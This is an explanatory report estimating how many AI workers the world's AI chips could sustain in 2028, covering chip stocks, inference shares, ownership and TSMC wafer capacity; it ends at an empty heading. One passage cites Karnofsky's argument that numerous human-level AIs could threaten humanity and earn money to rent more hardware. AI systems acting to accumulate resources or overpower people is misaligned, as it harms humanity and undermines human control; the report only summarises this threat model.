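# Could the world's AI chips run a large population of AI workers in 2028?

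## What does it mean for computing power to sustain AI workers?

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips in data centers, and each chip can do only so many calculations per second, which limits how much work AI can do at any moment. Researchers often express that limit as the number of full-time human workers who would do the same amount of work. According to the research group Epoch AI, economists might care about this number because companies have doubled their stock of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce, and with it the economy, could grow many times faster than today.

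The number of AI workers the world's chips could run in 2028 depends on how many chips exist by then, how much of their time goes to running trained models, and how much computing one worker's labour takes.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures speed as the number of these operations per second. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, has a top speed of about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s when it works with numbers 16 binary digits long. Data centers hold many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100e. The installed stock is the total H100e of all AI chips in existence at a given date.

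AI chips have two main uses, training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In inference, the finished model runs and produces output. Developers also run many experiments that never become products, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates research, training and inference. Research and training together make up R&D compute. Most AI chips can be used for either training or inference, but a chip runs no AI workers while it is being used for training.

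Language models read and write in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, a model needs about two FLOP for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 500 billion parameters needs about 10^12 FLOP per token. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps. It does all of its work in tokens, including reasoning, issuing commands to other software and reading the results.

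An AI worker is enough running AI to match the output of one full-time human, on tasks the AI can do. A single running copy of a model may amount to more or less than one worker, so the number of workers can differ greatly from the number of copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at those speeds would be 10 million to 100 million workers.

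### The formula

The basic calculation is a short one:

**AI workers = installed stock × share used for inference × utilisation ÷ compute per worker**

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's maximum FLOP/s that does useful work. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and demand rises and falls. Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% utilisation for inference in its estimate of AI workers.

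The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show the steps.

| Step | Invented value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | 10 million H100e | 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Share used for inference | 50% | 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 20% | 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Compute per worker | 10^14 FLOP/s (100 tokens per second at 10^12 FLOP each) | 10 million workers |

Every term multiplies or divides, so an error in any of them changes the answer by the same factor. If the share used for inference is 40% instead of 50%, the number of workers falls by a fifth. If a worker needs 10 tokens per second instead of 100, the number rises tenfold. The first three terms are hard to get wrong by more than a few times, but serious estimates of compute per worker differ by factors of hundreds.

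The number of AI workers also depends on the hours each one works. The example assumes an average of 100 tokens per second over the whole 168-hour week, but a full-time employee works only about 40 of those hours. If an AI worker needs 100 tokens per second for only 40 hours a week, the same chips, running all week, can cover 4.2 such shifts. The count then rises to 42 million, provided enough of the work can wait for nights and weekends. Published estimates treat working hours differently and seldom make this prominent.

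### Where the method came from

Holden Karnofsky published an influential early estimate in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wanted to show that AI could threaten humanity without superhuman intelligence, because systems with roughly human abilities could come to rival humans in number. The post claims that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

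The calculation is in a footnote and draws on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needs of such an AI from comparisons with biology. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The number is so large because training, which happens once, takes far more computation than running a copy.

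The computing power assumed for running each copy was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and switching to the central estimate for that input alone would cut the result to about 30 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that adopting all of the report's central assumptions would raise the number, because the first human-level AI would then arrive later and take far more computing power to train. The training figure also comes from a scenario set around 2036, so the estimate of several hundred million copies is of little use for predicting 2028.

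Karnofsky's result is a quantity of labour, in worker-years. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how fast the hardware is, and therefore on how quickly it completed the training. Hardware that completes a 10^30 FLOP training run in 100 days delivers about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s, enough to run more than a billion copies at once. If the same training took three years, the hardware could run only about 100 million.

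Later estimates therefore use speeds throughout, dividing the FLOP/s available for inference by the FLOP/s that one human-level AI needs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this for OpenAI's model GPT-4. Davidson put its training at 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies hardware delivering about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, that hardware could produce 3 million tokens per second. Davidson allowed 10 tokens per second for each human-equivalent, so the hardware could run 300,000 of them.

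Davidson also explained why the number should grow as models get bigger, even though bigger models need more computing to run. Suppose a developer makes both the model and its training data ten times larger. Training then takes 100 times as much computing, so finishing in the same time takes 100 times as much hardware. Each token takes only ten times as much computing, so that hardware can run ten times as many copies of the new model as the old training hardware could run of the old one. The method assumes that chips do as much useful work per second in inference as in training, but they usually do less.

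### One developer's chips or the world's

Karnofsky, Davidson and Amodei all count how many copies of a model could run on the hardware that trained it. This is a sensible measure of what one company could do in the first weeks after building a human-level AI, because its rivals would be using their own chips, long contracts would tie up much of the remaining supply, and a government might forbid the company from running such a valuable model on anyone else's servers.

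One objection is that the company would not stay within its own hardware for long. If it could turn computing power into skilled labour and its competitors could not, it could pay more for chips than any other customer. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2022, calling the several hundred million a starting point because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware. If several companies reached the same level, bidding against each other would change which of them ran the AI workers, but the total number of workers would stay much the same.

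Three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used just 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but their share may be climbing quickly. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026 and would take 40% to 50% of the next year's. He attributes this to the bidding advantage just described. A megawatt of computing costs about $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

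Patel doubted the most extreme version, where the two companies take 70% to 80% of new capacity in 2028. Prices would have to rise steeply before other owners gave up that much capacity, and safety rules that delay the best models would reduce the revenue that pays for it. But even a partial shift would bring the two kinds of count closer together. It would also slow the leading developers down because, as Epoch AI points out, once they hold a large share of the world's compute, their growth depends much more directly on how fast the industry can make chips.

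The world's stock of AI chips is the right starting point for estimating what the hardware could sustain in 2028. Two existing estimates use it. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed starts from a world stock of about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and estimates that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert human labour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the stock could do at most 8 million hours of human work per hour, if every chip ran inference.

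*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, follows the formula more closely. It starts with 6 million H200 chips (a version of the H100 with more memory) and assigns 60% of them to inference, enough for 450,000 servers of eight chips each. It assumes that each server produces 1,500 tokens per second in practice, half its maximum of 3,000, and that each worker uses 100. A server therefore supports 15 workers, and all the servers together support about 6.8 million. This figure counts only workers running at the same time. Since the post assumes a 40-hour week, spreading the work around the clock would multiply the figure by up to four.

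Epoch AI, by contrast, estimated that OpenAI's chips alone could sustain about 7 million digital workers in 2025. One company's chips could hardly have sustained as many workers as all the world's chips did a few months later. The two estimates are similar only because they define a worker differently.

### How many would be a large number

The smallest useful comparison is with the staff of the leading AI developers, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. A few tens of thousands of AI workers would have little noticeable effect on the world economy, but if they were assigned to AI research, they would outnumber the people now doing it. If they sped up that research, the resulting better AI could speed it up further. For this purpose, the example's hypothetical 10 million workers would be a huge population, a thousand times the human staff.

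Ordinary employment sets a much higher threshold. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The usual figure for knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs, is about 1 billion, which both Milkweed and the blog post use. That round number depends heavily on the definition. Forrester's *The Global Information Worker Population Swells To 1.25 Billion In 2018* counted anyone who used a phone, tablet or computer for work for about an hour a day, which includes many people who would not say they do office work. The market research firm's first count, in 2012, was 478 million.

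A larger benchmark is the entire human workforce. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for employment, projects 186 million unemployed people in 2026, a rate of 4.9%, as Lennon (2026) reported for UN News. This implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have work. Zaccone (2026), in a post to a mailing list about jobs, takes the same total from the agency's report. Many of these people farm, build, cook or care for others, which AI can't do without robots, however many chips are available. The billion or so knowledge workers are therefore the fairer comparison for AI that works through a computer, and 10 million AI workers would equal 1% of that number.

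### Capacity and ability

None of these counts shows that AI could take over that many jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a model may do some of them quickly and cheaply but fail at others no matter how much computing power it has. Epoch AI cautions that, despite its own figure, OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because OpenAI's models cannot fully substitute for people. In the 2026 podcast conversation with Patel, the host Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) also judged that models were still far from automating a white-collar worker's whole job.

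Capacity and ability affect each other because the compute a worker needs varies with the task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that in early 2026 an agent writing code or reports could produce 10 to 100 times as much as a person working without AI. On tasks that involved clicking through ordinary desktop software, the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time and humans 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. The same chips would therefore run many more AI programmers than AI clerks.

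Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs. A model that reasons at length before it acts, or tries a problem several times and keeps the best attempt, can do tasks that it fails when it answers immediately. Generating the extra tokens uses the same stock of chips. The first AI able to do a demanding job might need ten or a hundred times as many tokens as a later, more efficient model, so the chips could run only a tenth or a hundredth as many of these workers.

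## How much AI computing power is installed today?

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, or 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and between 12 million and 16 million H100e of that was running. Sales have grown fast since, and if they follow their recent trend, the total sold will reach about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, with 33 million to 42 million running.

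The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI chip sales. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e. By May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million. The Nvidia revenue data behind the January estimate stopped at October 2025, so one quarter's sales probably account for most of the difference.

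By this count, the blog post described earlier that estimated 6.8 million workers started from far too few chips. It assumed 6 million H200s, at most half of what was running by the end of 2025. Milkweed's figure of 4 million H100e for the end of 2024 is more plausible, because buyers had acquired almost 7 million by then but probably had only 3.6 million to 5 million in use.

### From revenue to chips

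Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number, mostly from revenue. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data.

Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's reported "Compute" revenue, which covers AI chips and servers but not the networking equipment that connects them. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, up from $11.3 billion two years earlier. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors. For example, Nvidia said that its Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of Compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025.

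The last step is to divide each model's revenue by its average price. Nvidia publishes no price list, so Epoch AI infers prices from press reports, analysts' estimates and component costs. For 2024, it uses $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200. For the GB200, the main early version of Blackwell, it uses $33,000 to $42,000.

When chip sales are estimated from revenue, a small change in the assumed price makes a large difference to the count. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the H100 and H200, which together make up most of its Hopper generation. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave rounded sales figures of 4 million Hopper chips outside China, for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells over the same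 period, which is slightly above Huang's figure for Hopper and about 15% below his figure for Blackwell. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), its total for the two generations is about 7% below Huang's.

The evidence is weaker for other makers. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates how many by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Its least certain figures are for Amazon's Trainium chips. The January data included a note that Amazon had probably received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. Some of the missing chips may have been waiting for installation. If none of the missing chips existed,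 the error would be about 400,000 H100e, or 2% of the world total.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges for most of its estimates, and the top of a typical range is about twice the bottom. These ranges are for individual chips and quarters, so the world total should be more accurate, provided the individual estimates aren't all too high or all too low.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

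Epoch AI converts chips to H100e using each chip's top speed with numbers 8 binary digits (bits) long. These are the ratios in its data for some of the main chips.

| Chip | Maker | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (weakened version for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
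| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 2.5 |

The H100's speed of 10^15 FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and AI companies now commonly use them to train and run models. A stock of 20 million H100e can therefore do 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits or 4 × 10^22 at 8 bits. Mixing the two, for example by combining the chips' 8-bit speed with their 16-bit utilisation, would make the estimated number of AI workers wrong by a factor of two.

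Counting at 8 bits rather than 16 usually makes little difference to the H100e total, because most chips, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits. Google's older TPU v4 is an exception. It is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so it counts as 0.14 of an H100 at 8 bits but would count as 0.28 at 16. Blackwell chips, unlike the H100, can also use 4-bit numbers, at twice their 8-bit speed. For a model that works well at 4 bits, a GB200 does as much arithmetic as about five H100s. As Blackwell chips replace older ones, an 8-bit count will increasingly understate the computing power available to anyone running models at 4 bits.

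A more serious problem for counting AI workers is that memory, rather than top speed, often limits a chip running a model. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but both count as one H100e. Epoch AI notes that its conversions are most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the limit.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this index and found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing power measured at 8 bits had grown by a factor of 2.6. The number of AI workers the chips can run has therefore probably been growing faster than the H100e total, though how much faster depends on how well the index represents the work that agents do.

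### What the count gets wrong

Epoch AI counts chips that are ready for installation, but not all of them are running yet. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before the finished server reaches a data center. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 16 million would have been running by then with a one-quarter delay, and 12 million with a two-quarter delay. These short delays make a large difference because sales are growing so quickly that the newest chips are a large part of the total.

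Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have worn out or that owners have switched off, but this has little effect on its total. It thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. The chips it recorded for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the total would have been only 8% lower.

Epoch AI's database covers the largest makers of AI chips but omits Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. It also leaves out gaming chips, which some people use for AI, and treats sales of Nvidia's cheaper L40 data center chip as zero. The list of makers is growing. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, too late to be included in any count of the 2025 stock.

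Smuggling changes where chips are but not how many exist, because smuggled chips have already been sold once. Trade data in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 to 120,000 chips, or at most about 1% of the world's stock. Smuggling matters more for China, whose companies held roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

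### How fast the stock is growing

The total computing power of all AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and it roughly tripled in 2025. The computing power sold per quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year, according to a newer estimate in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

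These rates are compatible because each year's sales after the 2023 surge were large compared with the existing stock, so the stock grew faster than sales did. As long as sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to the same rate.

Some signs suggest that sales growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI doesn't consider them statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by July 2026. Sales can also vary sharply between quarters. By You's estimate, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from one quarter to the next in 2026, to about 2 million H100e. Google had bought just under 1 million in the last quarter of 2025, so shipments must have been almost flat before they doubled.

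Epoch AI's published totals stop at the end of 2025, but we can estimate the present stock from the trend. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart based on the same 8-bit measure, puts sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100e. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, or about 26% a quarter, they would be 5.7 million, 7.1 million, 9.0 million and 11.3 million in the four quarters of 2026.

| | Sold so far | Running, if chips take one quarter to install | Running, if they take two |
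|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 7 million H100e | 5 million | 3.6 million |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 16 million | 12 million |
| End of 2026 (extrapolated) | 53 million | 42 million | 33 million |

The result for 2026 doesn't change much with the growth rate. If quarterly sales had only doubled over the year, the total sold would be 48 million H100e, and if they had tripled, it would be 57 million. Li's figure of 2.6 times for a year's growth in computing power gives about 52 million. The uncertainty about how many chips are running is larger than the differences between these totals.

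### A check against electricity

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers could supply 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, which allows a check on these conversions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that figure into a number of chips.

An H100 in a typical server needs 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's other parts. Networking and other computing equipment raise this to about 1,450 watts, so one gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.5 H100e, so one gigawatt of GB200s provides 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, a mix that gives 945,000 H100e per gigawatt.

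Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million, after allowing for some older chips and for uncertainty about the power figure. That is about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt. The uncertainty about power includes a 10% chance, in Epoch AI's view, that the 1.9 gigawatts covers cooling and other overheads, which would mean OpenAI had fewer chips.

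Estimating from OpenAI's spending gives nearly the same result. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was enough to rent 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year at the prices of the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate based on spending is 506,000 H100e and the one based on power is 384,000.

This is good evidence that 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt was about right for 2025, but OpenAI's chips can't confirm how many H100e are installed worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the 15 million H100e in its January count use more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly double that with servers, networking and cooling included. It calculated that power from the number of chips, so we can't use it to check the number. Huang's sales figures are the better test of the worldwide total. The number of H100e per gigawatt will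 rise as Blackwell and later chips replace Hoppers, so the 2025 figure is too low for data centers that open later.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five largest operators of data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's installed AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI (2026). Google had about a quarter of the total, mostly in TPUs. The five companies' true share may be slightly different, because Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. In 2026, Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

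Installed computing power is just as concentrated by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Google and Meta share their AI chips with the rest of their businesses, and the other companies that develop leading models own few of these chips. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each developer was using in December 2025. The last column compares its median estimates with the 16 million H100e that were running at the time, assuming chips take one quarter to install.

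| Developer | H100e in use | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running chips. If chips take two quarters to install, that would be 51% of the running chips, so Epoch AI's view that the top developers probably used less than half depends on installation being faster than that. The figure for OpenAI leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Including them could add around 25%.

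Much of the rest does work that has little to do with AI workers. Meta uses a large part of its chips, about half in mid-2025 by outside estimates, to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. Some of the remainder goes to smaller AI developers and to companies running models that anyone can download. All these chips count toward what the hardware could sustain, but their owners would have to give up other uses to run AI workers on them.

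The leading developers' share has probably risen during 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent in all of 2025, and growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. To add capacity, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e that its competitor SpaceXAI had built to develop its own models.

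## How many AI chips can TSMC's factories supply?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, to designs by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others, so the stock of chips in 2028 depends heavily on what its factories can produce. Its 3-nanometre process, the main one for new AI chips, has enough capacity in 2026 to supply about 38 gigawatts of Nvidia's newest chips a year. Phones and PCs need some of that capacity, so AI's share is just under 60% in 2026, enough for about 23 gigawatts. If the share rises to 86% in 2027, as the research firm SemiAnalysis expects, TSMC could supply 33 gigawatts even without new capacity.

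### From blank wafer to server

Every chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, builds transistors and wiring on the wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, and then add or remove material to follow the pattern. Patel said in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 masks. About 20 of them require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which draws the finest lines.

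TSMC calls its 3-nanometre process N3 and its 2-nanometre process N2. Each new process fits more transistors into the same area. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use an older family of processes, N5, while its Rubin chips use N3.

TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. The biggest die that a lithography machine can print measures 26 by 33 mm. A wafer has the area of about 80 such dies, but it yields fewer usable ones because the round edge wastes some space and defects ruin some dies. A Rubin chip contains two of these dies.

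The dies do the calculations but hold very little data, so each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory dies, which they produce on their own wafers. Ordinary computer memory would be far too slow. By Patel's figures, one stack of Rubin's HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge would move about 0.1.

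Next, TSMC mounts the dies and the HBM side by side on a base with dense wiring that connects them. It calls this packaging method CoWoS. Server makers then fit the packaged chips into racks along with ordinary processors, network chips and cooling. Each step needs its own factories, and a shortage at any step delays the finished server.

### What a gigawatt of chips needs

Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for each process, but outside estimates put N3 at about 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in mid-2026. At the top of that range, TSMC could make 2.1 million N3 wafers a year, enough for about 38 gigawatts of Rubin chips.

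AI gets only part of this output. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that AI uses just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027.

| Share of N3 wafers used for AI | At 160,000 wafers a month | At 175,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (2026) | 21 gigawatts a year | 23 gigawatts a year |
| 86% (forecast for 2027) | 30 | 33 |
| 100% | 35 | 38 |

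The capacity estimates are hard to check, but phone chips give a minimum. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers' chips will take 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Only about 40% of N3 output is left after AI chips, so total output must be at least 1.1 million wafers a year, or about 91,000 a month. The real figure is higher because PC processors and other chips also come out of that 40%, but we can't tell from this calculation how much higher.

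For 2026, the table leaves out a large part of TSMC's AI output because the calculation excludes Blackwell's N5-family wafers. Blackwell still outsells Rubin this year, according to Chiam and colleagues.

N2 will add to the supply, with an estimated capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC showed customers a chart in which capacity for the N2 family, including a variant called A16, grew about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. When an analyst asked in July whether that was still right, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered "now is bigger" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). At 70% a year, N2 would reach about 290,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, well above N3's present capacity.

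Phones use much of the early N2 output, but AMD is already using N2 for the main computing dies of its MI400 AI chip. Moving phone chips to N2 also leaves more N3 wafers for AI.

On the other hand, some "AI wafers" don't become AI chips. SemiAnalysis counts ordinary processors and network chips in AI's share of N3. A Rubin rack needs some of each, and Patel's 55,000 wafers probably include them. But AI agents are increasing demand for separate processors, which run the ordinary software the agents use. Patel thinks TSMC would rather supply these than AI chips, because it expects steadier growth from them.

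In August, Patel forecast that data centers would add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026 and 50 gigawatts in 2027. Blackwell chips can account for the difference between 23 and 30 gigawatts in 2026. The 2027 forecast is 17 gigawatts more than present N3 capacity could supply at AI's expected share of it, so it depends on new N3 lines, some N2 capacity and continued production of older chips.

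### Taking wafers from phones

Until 2026, most N3 wafers went into phones and PCs. Then Nvidia, Google and Amazon began moving their main AI chips to N3 within about a year. TSMC has given them priority because AI accounts for most of its growth and these customers can commit to orders years ahead. Phone makers that can't get enough N3 wafers have to keep selling older designs or move to N2 early.

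Falling phone sales could free more wafers for AI chips. Memory has become so expensive that phone prices are rising, and Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to cut their orders. They estimated that moving a quarter of the 437,000 phone wafers to AI in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more Rubins, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. Moving 5% would allow 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPUs. At 2.3 H100e per TPU, using the larger shift for TPUs would add about 3.5 million H100e, a sixth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

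Weak phone sales alone probably won't release a quarter of the wafers. Patel expects sales to fall mostly for cheap and mid-range phones, whose makers have little margin to absorb the cost of memory, while N3 chips go mainly into expensive models such as recent iPhones. Any wafers released also wouldn't add to the 2027 forecast, because an 86% share for AI already requires phones and PCs to lose nearly all of their N3 supply.

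These estimates imply that each wafer yields between six and seven Rubins, since a quarter of the phone wafers, about 109,000, would make 700,000. At 175,000 wafers a month, N3 could therefore supply about 8 million Rubins a year with AI's 2026 share of those wafers, or nearly 12 million with its expected 2027 share. Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt would make about 350,000 Rubins, which leaves about 2,900 watts for each one. That is plausible compared with 2,090 watts for a GB200.

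But six or seven is low, given that a wafer has room for the dies of up to 40 Rubins. Defects and the rack's other N3 chips must account for much of the difference. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. If the firm has been too cautious, each wafer will supply more computing power than these totals suggest.

### Why TSMC can't expand quickly

TSMC has said all year that it is short of capacity. In June, Wei told reporters that the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, he called the gap between demand and supply very big. In October the gap was still large, and customers were raising their orders as fast as TSMC was expanding. Wei couldn't tell whether the gap would grow or shrink (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

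TSMC's immediate problem is a shortage of cleanrooms, the nearly dust-free halls where chips are made. It has nowhere to put more machines until it builds more cleanrooms. A fab takes two or three years to build, by Patel's estimate, while Amazon has finished data centers in eight months. Chiam and colleagues concluded in March that TSMC would not be able to meet demand for another two years.

TSMC was also slow to increase its investment. The AI boom began at the end of 2022, but the company's yearly investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC has since raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, though Wei said that part of the increase covers higher equipment prices, not extra capacity. In July, Wei explained why TSMC doesn't build everything its customers ask for. He said each customer's forecast is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because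 every chief executive expects to win. TSMC makes its own estimate and sends staff to check that customers' data centers will be ready for the chips.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned level, but it has made an exception for N3. These dates for the new fabs come from AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the company's October call, except the first Tainan date, which comes from the call itself.

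| New N3 fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second fab) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (a further fab, announced in October) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second fab) | 2028 |

Of the new fabs, only the two that open in 2027 are likely to add many chips to those running in 2028. A wafer spends months in the fab, packaging and server assembly add more time, and installing the server can take another quarter or two. A new fab also starts with low output and takes time to increase it. Most chips from the fabs that open in 2028 will therefore reach data centers in 2029 or later. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, the successor to N2, in 2028, so most A14 chips will also reach data centers in 2029 or later.

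In the meantime, TSMC is increasing N3 production in its existing buildings by converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers and moving some of the work on N3 wafers to other fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push N3 output above its official capacity in the second half of 2026. However, converting N5 lines removes capacity that could be used for Blackwell, which is made with the N5 family of processes.

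Equipment is becoming a second obstacle. In July, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. By October, he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, according to the transcript 张 published in *台积电法说会*. In a speech reported in December, Wei said half-jokingly that TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers because "they did not give us enough tools" (Edser, 2026, *They did not give us enough tools*). The heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials were among his targets (Shilov, 2026, *Remember his face*).

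### The lithography limit

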